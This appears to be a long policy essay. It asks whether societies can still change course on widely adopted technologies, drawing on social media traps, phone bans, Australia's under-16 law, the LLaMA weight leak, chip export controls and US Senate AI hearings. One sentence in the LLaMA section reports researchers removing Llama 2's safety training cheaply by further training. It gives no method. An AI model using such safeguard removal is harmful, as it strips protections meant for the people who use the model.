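The biologists of the 1970s postponed experiments that hardly anyone had done yet, and human cloning never had any customers. Social media, by contrast, had 5.24 billion active users by late 2025, and a typical user spent more than two hours a day on it, according to *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026). If societies can still change course with something so popular, then the number of people already using AI does not make it too late to steer.

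Eisikovits (2024), a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Boston, argues in *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* that Americans have already changed course on smartphones and social media. He recalls that for about 15 years people treated both as a fact of life. Then evidence emerged that they were harming teenagers, school districts across the country began to ban phones, and some adults went back to flip phones. "What seemed fixed turned out to be alterable," he writes. He wants people to adopt AI piecemeal, judging it separately in each field, instead of accepting that it is coming everywhere.

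His example refutes the claim that nobody can change anything once a technology is popular. But a pupil who hands in a phone at nine gets it back at three, so a school ban changes much less than the phone did. There are also general reasons to expect late changes to be small.

### Why late changes cost more

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what scholars now call the Collingridge dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply, but they do not know what harm it will do. By the time they find out, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. One of his examples is a British royal commission of the early 1900s, which thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

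Social media may pose a worse dilemma than Collingridge described, because even after 20 years researchers disagree about the harm, and a government that waited for certainty would still not have acted. Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*, note that large reviews have found only small associations between social media use and adolescents' mental health. A small average association can hide serious harm to a few children, and it may not be causal.

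The historian Thomas Hughes used technological momentum, the inertia that Dafoe thinks scholars overrate, to explain why technologies become harder to change. He argued that society shapes a technology while it is young, but that the technology increasingly shapes society as it matures. One of his cases was hydrogenation, a family of chemical processes that make hydrogen react under high pressure. The German company BASF used high-pressure chemistry to make ammonia, which went into explosives during the First World War. After the war its engineers and equipment were underused, so it turned to making methanol and then petrol from coal. The petrol was too expensive to compete with imported oil, but in 1933 IG Farben, which BASF was by then part of, obtained a price guarantee from the new Nazi government.

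Hughes thought that a government or a big enough shock could overcome a mature system's momentum and redirect it, though this would be much harder than when the system was young.

Héder (2021) suggests in *AI and the resurrection of Technological Determinism* that governments are so eager to regulate AI because a few actors could commit later generations to a particular path. Copying software costs almost nothing, so a digital technology can become established much faster than a chemical plant.

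### How three users can decide a market

Luck can determine which technology gains this momentum. The economist Brian Arthur studied buyers who choose between two technologies, each of which gets better as more people adopt it, an effect economists call increasing returns. *Path Dependence*, an article on economic history, gives the example of railway gauges. A gauge is more valuable to a railway if more of the connecting railways use it.

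Suppose two messaging apps, A and B, start with no users. For half of all newcomers, A is worth 10 and B is worth 8, and for the other half the values are reversed. Each existing user adds 1 to an app's value. People arrive one at a time, in random order, and join whichever app is worth more to them. If the two are equal, they join the one they would prefer if neither had users.

At first everyone joins their favourite. But once A is three users ahead, every newcomer joins A, because even those who prefer B like it better by only 2 points, and A's lead is worth at least 3.

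Until one app is three ahead, each arrival is like the toss of a coin. If A leads by *d* users (a negative number when B is ahead), the chance that A takes the whole market is

$$P(A)=\frac{d+3}{6}.$$

Although the two apps are equally good and start out equally popular, one ends up with everybody. The chance that it is A is 50% before anyone joins, 67% after one person has joined A, and 83% if the next person joins A too. On average, the outcome is fixed after nine people have joined.

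Reversing the result becomes more expensive as A's lead, $d$, grows. To win back a newcomer who prefers B, a government would have to pay a little more than $d-2$, which is just over 1 when A leads by three users and just over 18 when it leads by 20. This is why Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, concluded that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not easily shift a locked-in economy.

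The winner can also be the worse technology. Suppose everyone agrees that A is worth 10 plus 1 for each existing user, and B is worth 4 plus 3 for each existing user. The first person joins A, because 10 is more than 4. The second also joins A, which is now worth 11 while B is still worth 4, and so does everyone after that. Yet if each had ten users, B would be worth 34 to a newcomer and A only 20. Ten people on A would all gain by moving to B together, but none would gain by moving alone.

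The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that markets seldom get stuck like this for long, because the owner of a better technology can make money by paying people to switch. They re-examined the standard example, the QWERTY keyboard, and found little reliable evidence that its rival was faster. Social networks partly support their case, since Facebook overtook MySpace, the earlier market leader. But people who left MySpace mostly joined another social network. A company can profit by attracting users to its own platform, while it is much harder to make money from people who would rather nobody used one.

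### What students would pay for everyone to leave

Arthur assumed that people who do not use a technology are no worse off when others adopt it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption for social media in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. In an experiment, they asked more than 1,000 American college students about TikTok, Instagram and, for comparison, map apps.

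The researchers first asked each student how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. They then asked how much the student would need if other participants at the same university were also asked to deactivate, as some presumably would. Finally, they asked how much the student would pay, or need to be paid, to have all participants at the university deactivate together.

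The offers involved real money. The researchers would later draw a sum at random, and a student would get that offer only if their earlier answers implied they would accept it. A student who asked for too much could therefore miss an offer they wanted. The table shows the average answers.

| For four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment a user wanted to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment a user wanted if some others might leave too | $39 | $37 |
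| What a user would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| The same, averaged over users and non-users | $43 | $9 |

Students wanted money to leave TikTok on their own, but were willing to pay to have everyone on campus leave. Compared with a campus where nobody uses TikTok, the average user is $24 worse off when everyone uses it. Someone who left alone would lose a further $55, for a total loss of $79. Each user therefore stays, although the average user would be better off if all of them left.

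Fear of missing out was the most common reason students gave for using a platform they wished did not exist. About 40% of these TikTok users and 76% of these Instagram users named it as their main reason. By contrast, only 5% of students wanted to live without map apps.

A common rule can solve this kind of lock-in. An individual can choose only between −$24 and −$79, but a rule for the whole campus can offer zero, without requiring anyone to have more willpower or be braver than their friends. A half-enforced rule leaves most of the pressure in place, since the second row of the table shows that users still wanted $39 to give up TikTok when only some people might leave.

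Users disagreed more than the averages suggest. About 60% of TikTok users would have paid something for everyone to leave, but only 46% of Instagram users would, and people who enjoy a platform lose out when it goes. The answers were also not fully consistent. Only 33% of TikTok users said yes when asked simply whether they would prefer a world without it. This may be because some people would like four weeks without TikTok on one campus but would not want to abolish it.

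Bursztyn and colleagues would regulate features that make life worse for people without an account, such as TikTok hiding comments from them. They do not recommend a ban for adults. Some of the researchers have also founded a company, Nomo, which organizes group breaks from social media. That gives them a financial interest in the idea of a collective trap, though their method of asking for prices is standard.

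### Phones in schools

Schools are a good place for a phone rule that applies to everyone, because many of a pupil's friends are in the same building and teachers can see who has a phone. By the end of 2024 about 40% of the world's education systems had banned phones in schools, and by early 2026 34 American states and the District of Columbia prohibited or restricted them. These restrictions spread quickly even though nearly every teenager owns a phone.

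The measured benefits of school phone bans are modest. In a 2016 article, Louis-Philippe Beland and Richard Murphy studied 91 English schools that banned phones at different times. They found that test scores rose by about 6% of a standard deviation, with most of the gain among the weakest pupils. Swedish economists repeated the analysis in Sweden and found no effect. In Florida, David Figlio and Umut Özek found that suspensions rose in the first year of a ban, as schools punished pupils for breaking it, and that test scores improved in the second.

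In a 2025 study, Victoria Goodyear and colleagues compared 30 English secondary schools. Pupils at schools with strict rules used their phones less during the school day, but their total use across the week was not significantly lower, and their mental wellbeing was no better. Schools adopted bans partly to help pupils concentrate, and reducing phone use during the school day may be enough for that. It is less useful for reversing the effects of smartphones on childhood.

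### Australia's age limit

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required certain platforms to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. Platforms that don't comply face fines, but children and their parents do not. The country's internet regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, considered that the law covered ten platforms, including YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat and Instagram.

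Platforms acted quickly, and by mid-January they had removed, deactivated or restricted more than 4.7 million accounts, according to Jahangir and Scott's *Early Lessons from Australia's Teen Social Media Ban* (2026). Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, says it removed about 1.5 million in the first year, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026). But these counts are a poor measure of the ban's success, because one child may have several accounts and can open another.

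Surveys of children are more useful. The eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026) surveyed the same 803 children aged 10 to 15 shortly before the law took effect and about three months after. The share with an account on a restricted platform fell by about a fifth, from 52.4% to 42.1%, but the share who had used such a platform in the previous four weeks fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. Many had never needed their own account, because anyone can watch YouTube without logging in and children can borrow a parent's or friend's account.

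An independent study by Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), *Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act*, found even less change. It followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 over the same three months. The News' *Australia teen social media ban has little impact* quotes its conclusion that there was "insufficient evidence" of any substantial early effect on those under 16. Use hardly changed among 12- and 13-year-olds, fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds, and rose among those aged 16 and over, whom the law does not cover. Without the older group for comparison, a seasonal change could look like an effect of the law.

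The results so far are better evidence of weak enforcement than of what happens when a whole age group has to leave social media. They do not show that teenagers are too attached to it for any law to work. In the official survey, half of the children who still had an account said that the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and another 18% said that it had estimated their age wrongly. Some children did evade the rule, and 37% said they had given their age as 16 or over. Few used more elaborate methods, such as software that makes a user appear to be in another country, perhaps because they had no need to.

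The collective trap still showed signs of loosening. The share of children who agreed that most kids their age used social media fell from 85.1% before the law to 74.0% three months later. The share who thought that those without it were missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%. The share of parents who felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed was already low, and fell only from 22.6% to 17.3%. If fear of missing out keeps children on the platforms, these beliefs should change first. But children might also give these answers after months of publicity about a ban, even if their friends were still online.

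The law also had drawbacks. Among parents whose children had recently used social media, the share who did not know about that use rose from 23.3% to 33.3%. Children moved some of their time to messaging and games, and the share using Pinterest, which the law did not cover, rose from 16.6% to 21.8%. Most children noticed no change in their wellbeing after three months, but this is weak evidence about the long run, especially since most were still using the platforms.

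The government responded by tightening enforcement. In October 2026 the communications minister said she expected court action against five platforms, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to sue Facebook, TikTok for alleged breaches of ban*. The government had also doubled the maximum fine to A$109.2 million. Reddit has challenged the law in the country's highest court. The lower house has also passed a bill that would make platforms protect children from design features such as endless scrolling and from AI chatbots that encourage emotional dependence, according to 정 and 신 in *12세 소녀 죽음 부른 SNS 막으면 끝?*.

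Internazionale's *I divieti contro i social media funzionano?* (2026) names France, Spain, India and Britain among the countries following Australia's example. It also reports that in August Meta agreed to pay up to 18 billion dollars and change its products to settle a case over addictive features. If platforms make those changes, the changes will affect children who keep their accounts as well as those who lose them.

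Schools and governments have restricted some uses of smartphones and social media. Many pupils can no longer use a phone in class, and platforms in Australia can no longer lawfully accept a 13-year-old's account. But children still own smartphones, the same companies run the same platforms, and most Australian children under 16 still use social media. Eisikovits is right that society can still correct a technology after mass adoption, but his example supports only the hope of changing how people use AI, not of withdrawing it.

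### Will there be time to choose with AI?

Some uses of AI create traps like the one on campus. A student who would rather write her own essays may use a chatbot because she believes her classmates do and will get better grades. A supervised exam removes that pressure for all of them at once. A company whose foreign competitors replace their staff with AI is in a harder position, because its own government's rules do not bind those competitors. This is the race argument again, and the Australian law does not show how to answer it, because platforms can obey that law by giving up children in Australia while keeping their adult users there, so they do not lose the market to a rival.

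Society's ability to change course also depends on how quickly people come to rely on AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that this will take decades. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society slowly. A company can release a better model within months, but a hospital or a bank then has to find a use for it, reorganise its work and satisfy its regulators. Factory owners took about 40 years to redesign their buildings around electric motors, and gained little from the motors until they did. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain in control and more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI systems. They would therefore prepare society to notice and correct mistakes rather than restrict who may build the models.

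This account of how organisations change is plausible, but its optimism fits poorly with the history of social media. Facebook opened to the general public in 2006, and Australia's age limit took effect 19 years later. Slow adoption gives a society time to choose, but it may spend that time arguing about whether there is a problem. Social media also spread quickly because people could adopt it without asking an employer or a regulator, as they can with chatbots.

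Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues were much more pessimistic in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that humans could lose control of their societies even if no AI system seizes power or misbehaves. Like Drago, they think states look after their citizens partly because they depend on them to work, including as soldiers and officials willing to carry out orders. They say the same of companies, which need workers and customers. If AI does this work better and more cheaply, states and companies that keep using people will fall behind, and the need for people will shrink.

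The loss in one area then makes it harder to resist in another. Citizens normally use the state to restrain companies, but a state that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to citizens. Culture could shift too if AI systems produce most of what people read and watch. Every step may look reasonable to the company or ministry that takes it. As in Arthur's model, nobody has to intend the result, but here the result is worse. People who want to leave the campus trap can still demand a common rule, whereas in this account people gradually lose the power to get one.

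One objection is that political power does not depend so directly on work. Pensioners do little paid work but are influential in most democracies because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live in states that still depend on everyone else's labour, and that no democracy has ever had to survive without that dependence. There is therefore no direct precedent to settle the point. Oil states are again the nearest comparison, but they include Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil. This suggests that strong institutions might outlast the need for workers if they are in place first.

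Adoption figures published in 2026 show that many people have tried generative AI but far fewer depend on it. In January, Microsoft estimated that about one in six people worldwide had used a generative AI tool in the second half of 2025. The same month, Gallup reported that 12% of American employees surveyed in late 2025 used AI at work every day and nearly half never did. These numbers fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account better. Most employers could still have given up AI, or limited it, without much disruption.

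But such surveys count people who use AI, while Kulveit and colleagues worry about work that no longer involves people. A firm where every employee uses a chatbot has a high adoption rate and still needs all its employees. If one manager directs AI agents that have replaced 50 colleagues, a survey of employees records a single user. A better warning sign would be a fall in the share of income that goes to wages, or in the number of tasks that an organisation could still do without its AI systems.

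Since nobody can reliably predict a technology's effects, Collingridge thought people should prefer choices that are easy to correct. For example, a hospital that uses AI to read scans can keep training radiologists and have them read some scans unaided. This costs money every year and may look wasteful while the system works well, but without it the hospital would have nobody to take over if the system turned out to be missing tumours.

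## Leaked model weights and AI chips: what can be recalled

A hospital can switch off an AI system it regrets buying, but a company cannot get a model's weights back after releasing them. The best-known case is LLaMA, a language model that Meta announced on 24 February 2023.

OpenAI and Google let outsiders use their newest models only through the companies' servers. Meta instead gave the weights to researchers who applied, under a non-commercial licence. On 3 March somebody shared the files on the message board 4chan, and anyone could then download them. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called this the first public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary AI model.

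Meta tried to contain the leak. On 6 March it asked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, to remove copies, and two weeks later it sent GitHub a copyright notice about a program that downloaded the weights. Both sites complied. But the files were also on BitTorrent, a system in which everyone who downloads a file passes pieces of it on to others, so there was no central server to shut down. Every copy is exact, and an internet search can't find copies on disconnected hard drives.

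Removing most copies of the leaked weights achieves very little, because one surviving copy is enough to replace all the others. If *N* people hold copies, and Meta can get each of them to delete theirs with probability *p*, the chance that no copy survives is $p^N$. With 1,000 holders and a 99% success rate, that chance is about 0.004%.

Georgi Gerganov wrote free software for running LLaMA on an ordinary computer, and eight days after the leak the programmer Simon Willison had the model running on his laptop. The software could store each weight in 4 bits, which shrank the smallest version of LLaMA to a 4-gigabyte file (Willison, 2023).

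Two days later, *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) described a chatbot made at Stanford. The researchers had further trained the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers written by an OpenAI model. This cost less than $600, and in a preliminary test Alpaca behaved much like the OpenAI model. The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023) reports that a variant could run on a $55 computer the size of a credit card. But Tatsunori Hashimoto, one of Alpaca's creators, told the newspaper that much of its performance came from LLaMA. The $600 covered only the last step of training, after Meta had paid for the expensive part. Meta had intended LLaMA for academic researchers, so Alpaca probably did not depend on the leak.

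The Stanford team soon took down its public demonstration, partly because of hosting costs and the model's faults. It could do that because the demonstration ran on a server, but the team had already published the recipe for the model.

### From accident to policy

In June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to ask how the company had assessed the risk of releasing LLaMA. Their letter for the U.S. Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023) called the leak of the model regrettable but predictable. They pointed out that ChatGPT refused to write a note asking for money while posing as someone's son, but LLaMA wrote it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can correct such a fault for every user at once. But the senators wrote that models like LLaMA, once released, "will always be available to bad actors".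 They also acknowledged that open models help small firms compete and let outside researchers find faults.

Meta did not change course. It had told Vice that its release strategy balanced responsibility and openness. According to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*, Zuckerberg reaffirmed his commitment to open science at a staff meeting after the letter. In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 as an open-weight model (anyone may download the weights) and allowed many commercial uses. A year later it did the same with Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights.

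Meta did not authorise the first release, which was a leak, but it chose to publish Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. The leak may have influenced that choice by showing Meta how much work outsiders would do on its models for free, but it did not force Meta to publish either model. Meta could have kept Llama 2 on its own servers, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, whose weights have never appeared in public.

Meta's deliberate releases also did more than the leak to put capable models beyond recall. The leaked LLaMA was soon out of date, and its successors were far better. Llama 2's chat version came with safety training, which makes a model refuse some requests, but anyone who holds the weights can train them further. Later in 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues reported that they had largely removed this safety training from one version for less than $200. In April 2026 Meta replaced Llama in its own services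 with a new model, Muse Spark, but the copies of Llama on other people's computers still work.

### Can a technology be uninvented?

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that nuclear weapons can, in a qualified sense, be uninvented, though people often say they can't. Their argument depends on the distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge. They define explicit knowledge as knowledge that can be stored and copied "in written documents or computer files" (quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*). Tacit knowledge is skill that nobody has put into words, so people mostly learn it by working with those who have it.

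The two sociologists studied the spread of nuclear weapons and the recollections of their designers, and concluded that tacit knowledge is crucial to weapons design. If design work stops and the last designers retire without training successors, a later generation would have to reinvent part of the craft. Britain's experience fits this conclusion, since its first test, in 1952, came more than five years after it decided to build a bomb, even though several of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos during the war.

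An American experiment in the 1960s suggests that designing a nuclear weapon is less of an obstacle. Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* describes how the Livermore laboratory recruited three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons, gave them only unclassified sources and asked for a credible design. They produced one, but did not have to build it. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists what else a country would need, including enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, specialists in several fields and a test site.

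A trained model is very different from a bomb design. Nobody can fully explain in words how LLaMA writes a sentence, so its ability resembles tacit skill. Yet all of that ability is stored in a computer file, which people can copy perfectly without understanding it. If everyone who built LLaMA had retired in March 2023, the leaked copies would have worked just as well.

MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument applies better to the skill of training the next model. Engineers have to select and clean trillions of words of text, keep thousands of chips working together for weeks, and notice early when something is going wrong. They publish some of what they learn, but much of it remains in private code and in the habits of particular teams. Meta's experience may show how much this matters. In April 2025 it announced Behemoth, a model with about two trillion parameters, but never released it despite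 having plenty of chips and money. This is only weak evidence, because companies drop products for many reasons.

The skill of training AI models would still take a long time to disappear. Uninventing the bomb requires a whole generation without practice, whereas thousands of people now train AI models and take what they know with them when they change jobs. A halt of a year or two would erode very little of that knowledge. AI could also help preserve the skill, because an open-weight model that can do much of an AI engineer's work stores that part of the skill in a file.

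Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that to make disarmament hard to reverse, a country has to unmake the whole system behind its weapons, including materials, institutions and skills. For AI, the main materials are chips, which can't be downloaded.

### What it takes to train a frontier model

In 2024, Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model with about 70 times as much compute as it had used for the largest LLaMA model 17 months earlier. It used up to 16,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, which would have cost about half a billion dollars at roughly $30,000 each and could draw 11 megawatts of electricity, not counting cooling and the rest of the data centre. A single H100 would have needed about 3,000 years to do the same training. The leading companies have since built much larger clusters.

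The supply of these chips depends on a few companies. NVIDIA designs most AI chips but does not manufacture them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the advanced ones, and three companies make almost all of the fast memory that goes with them. TSMC prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell one to China. Chinese factories use older machines, which have to print each fine layer in several passes. This raises costs and ruins more chips.

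Lithography relies partly on tacit knowledge, which engineers take with them when they change employers. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen, some of whom had worked for ASML, had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine. It had not yet produced working chips, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for that.

Governments can therefore intervene at several points, some of them outside the United States. A US Senate bill would compel the Netherlands and Japan, which both make chipmaking equipment, to match American restrictions, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026).

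### Four years of export controls

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. NVIDIA responded by designing slower chips that stayed within the limits. A year later, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the rules in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a much broader rule, which would have required licences to export advanced chips worldwide and to export some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. In November 2025 it blocked the B30A, a weakened version of NVIDIA's newest generation of chips. According to The Decoder's *U.S. blocks Nvidia's downsized AI chip*, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had calculated that even this version would be more than twice as powerful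 as the best chip from China's Huawei.

A month later President Trump allowed sales of the H200, which is a generation older than the blocked chip but fully capable of training modern AI models, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Officials apparently hoped that selling it would slow China's efforts to make its own chips. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* formalized the change. It told officials to judge each application on its merits instead of presuming refusal, but limited the number of chips of a given type going to China to half the number going to American customers.

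By then Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that rented foreign chips could provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that gives Chinese-owned companies access to more processing power than roughly 760 H200 chips provide. That is about a twentieth of the cluster that trained Llama 3.1. The rule counts linked sites together, so companies can't avoid the limit by spreading work across them. According to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026), data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

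The same rule formally abolished the Biden administration's unenforced control on model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that it also tightened restrictions on factories that make or package chips for designers without American approval. The government has thus concentrated on chips, which have only a few suppliers to supervise.

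Smugglers have weakened the controls, though nobody knows by how much. The Center for a New American Security, another think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. A cluster like Meta's needs more than 10,000 chips, but 140,000 would fill almost nine of them. In November 2026 a former OpenAI researcher claimed in a social media post that four Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, had trained their latest models on NVIDIA chips that the United States bars from export to China. The claim remains unconfirmed.

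American officials have also hesitated to enforce the rules. In 2024 the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting NVIDIA chips to China. Two years later the treasury secretary complained that the department had been slow to restrict sales to the company. According to ETV Bharat, Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have held back to protect relations with China. If so, the chips were easier to get because of a political choice that officials could change.

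### How far behind are the followers?

The research institute Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best models of any kind. In early 2026 it put the average gap between Chinese and American models since 2023 at about seven months. Many of the leading open-weight models were Chinese by then, so the difference between the two figures partly reflects how Epoch converted benchmark scores into months. Both estimates leave out models that companies have not released publicly, so when Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos to selected partners, its lead was longer than a comparison of public models could show.

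We also can't tell from these gaps what the export controls achieved, since China might have been behind without them. Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times, relays a CNBC report that American models could pull further ahead through 2027 because of tighter access to chips and efforts to limit distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, much as the Stanford team did with Alpaca. Tao also cites Chinese analysts who expect the controls to speed up the switch to Chinese chips. A state newspaper has an obvious reason to say that American controls will backfire, but the US government had the same worry when it allowed the H200.

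### The falling price of a given capability

A more general objection to controlling chips is that researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates how quickly this happens. Models in one family, such as the different sizes of LLaMA, share a training method but use different amounts of compute, so comparing them reveals how much extra compute helps. If *C* is the training compute, the capability is roughly

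$$k\ln C+b,$$

where *k* measures the benefit of more compute and *b* the quality of the methods. If better methods raise *b* by $\Delta b$ in a year, developers can reach the same capability with compute smaller by a factor of

$$g=e^{\Delta b/k}.$$

For the first LLaMA family, *k* is 0.18 and $\Delta b$ is 0.30, which gives a factor of about 5 a year, with a plausible range of 2 to 10. The estimate rises to 8 if the comparison uses the models with the best methods instead of the most capable ones. For the Llama 2 family, the factor is 4 with either comparison.

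An influential estimate from 2024 held that better methods had made training 22,000 times more efficient in about a decade. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds slower progress over a longer period, and can account for a factor of about 3,360 at the scale of large training runs in 2023. Most of that gain came from replacing an older type of neural network with the transformer. For very small runs, the paper suggests the improvement may have been only twentyfold, less than the improvement in hardware over the same time.

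The next table converts these estimates into the time until a hundredth of the original compute is enough, assuming each pace continues.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Years until 1% of the compute is enough |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, very small runs | 1.3× | 15 |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, large 2023 runs | 2.3× | 5.7 |
| The 2024 estimate | 2.7× | 4.6 |
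| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Llama 2 | 4× | 3.3 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, LLaMA, best methods | 8× | 2.2 |

Given this spread, a limit on compute that keeps a dangerous capability out of most people's reach might work for two years or for six, and a government would have to keep lowering it. If most gains come from rare breakthroughs like the transformer, progress will also be uneven and hard to predict.

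The objection is weaker when it comes to the gap between leaders and followers, because the leaders can use the better methods too. Suppose a follower knows the same methods but has only $1/R$ of the leader's compute, and that each side's effective compute, meaning its compute multiplied by the efficiency of its methods, grows by a factor *G* every year. The follower is then behind by

$$\frac{\ln R}{\ln G}\text{ years}.$$

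If compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency fivefold, *G* is 20. A follower with a tenth of the compute is then about nine months behind, and one with a hundredth is about 18 months behind. Faster progress shortens the delay but does not remove it. On these assumptions, even a very effective chip embargo would delay a determined rival by months rather than decades. The delay could be valuable if somebody used it to prepare, but it would not stop the rival from getting the technology.

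A model can also become cheaper to run without becoming much cheaper to train. Zuckerberg said that the smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, was nearly as powerful as the largest Llama 2, with 70 billion. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of text. Meta trained the smaller model on 7.5 times as much text, so training it took about 86% as much compute as training the larger one. But it uses only about a ninth as much compute for each word it writes. Meta paid for the training, and everyone who later downloaded the model benefited from the lower running costs.

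### Which decisions remain

Once an open-weight model is released, no one can recall its capabilities or those people can add by training it further. The main limit on its use is hardware. Even at 4 bits per weight, the largest Llama 3.1 model needs about 200 gigabytes of memory, which is too much for an ordinary laptop but manageable for a small company or a criminal group. Running thousands of copies at once takes a data centre, so controls on chips can limit how much people do with a model they already have.

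A developer can withdraw a model that exists only on its own servers. The Commerce Department's suspension order to Anthropic in June 2026 worked because customers did not have the weights. If someone had stolen the weights first, the order would have stopped the paying customers but not the thief. Whether anyone can recall a model therefore depends partly on how well the company guards its weights.

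Someone has to train a model before anyone can download it. Whether a more capable one appears next year depends on the few organisations with enough chips and on the governments that decide who may buy those chips. Its developer then has to choose whether to publish the weights.

American policymakers have discussed restricting Chinese open-weight models, and according to Singh, developers in China are worried about it. A ban could stop American companies from building products on these models, but it could not remove the copies people have already downloaded. Meta's notices to Hugging Face and GitHub in 2023 could not do that either.

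## Hearings, laws and data-centre limits: what governments did

Governments can still decide what a developer must do before it releases its next model, even though nobody can recall one that has already been published. When American senators considered such requirements in 2023, several people in the room described AI as something no law could hold back.

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses at six hearings on AI oversight, which a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interest they represented, then grouped passages of about three lines into themes. Three beliefs recurred: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies building it are advancing American values.

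The technology industry was certainly well represented among the witnesses. Leach says they came overwhelmingly from it, though her evidence is a little imprecise. She counts ten out of sixteen, but 21 people testified, and she classes two well-known academics, Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, partly as industry.

William Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, told the senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle" because the algorithms are public and anyone can easily send software across the world. Senator Cory Booker had used the same image at an earlier hearing. Dally was right about software that is already public, but building the next frontier model also requires the chips that NVIDIA sells.

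Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described a choice between releasing AI gradually, so that people have time to come to terms with it, and building a very powerful system in secret and releasing it all at once. Leach calls this a false choice because it leaves out the option of not building the system.

Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, raised the option of a pause because some experts had just called for one in an open letter. "I don't think it's going to happen," he said. He compared AI to a gold rush with very few law enforcers. Leach concludes that a belief in inevitability led Blumenthal to dismiss legislation that would slow AI or meaningfully shape it.

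His words can also be read as a case for legislation, since a gold rush is lawless when nobody enforces rules, and legislators are responsible for changing that. Two months later Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley published a framework under which companies would need a licence to develop the most advanced models, and an independent body could grant or refuse it. Blumenthal apparently doubted that the companies would stop by themselves, but he did not think that Congress was powerless.

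Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, also fits Leach's argument poorly. He told the same hearing that artificial general intelligence could be worth at least $14 quadrillion, which he called "a huge magnet in the future pulling us forward". Yet he had signed the letter asking for a pause. Leach read transcripts and did not interview the senators, so her study can show which beliefs appeared together but not which of them caused a decision.

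She also notes that industry witnesses called AI unstoppable while warning that heavy regulation would stall it. These claims can both be true if AI is inevitable worldwide but any one country can drive it away. That is the race argument, which depends on what China would do rather than on the technology itself being unstoppable.

### Three manifestos

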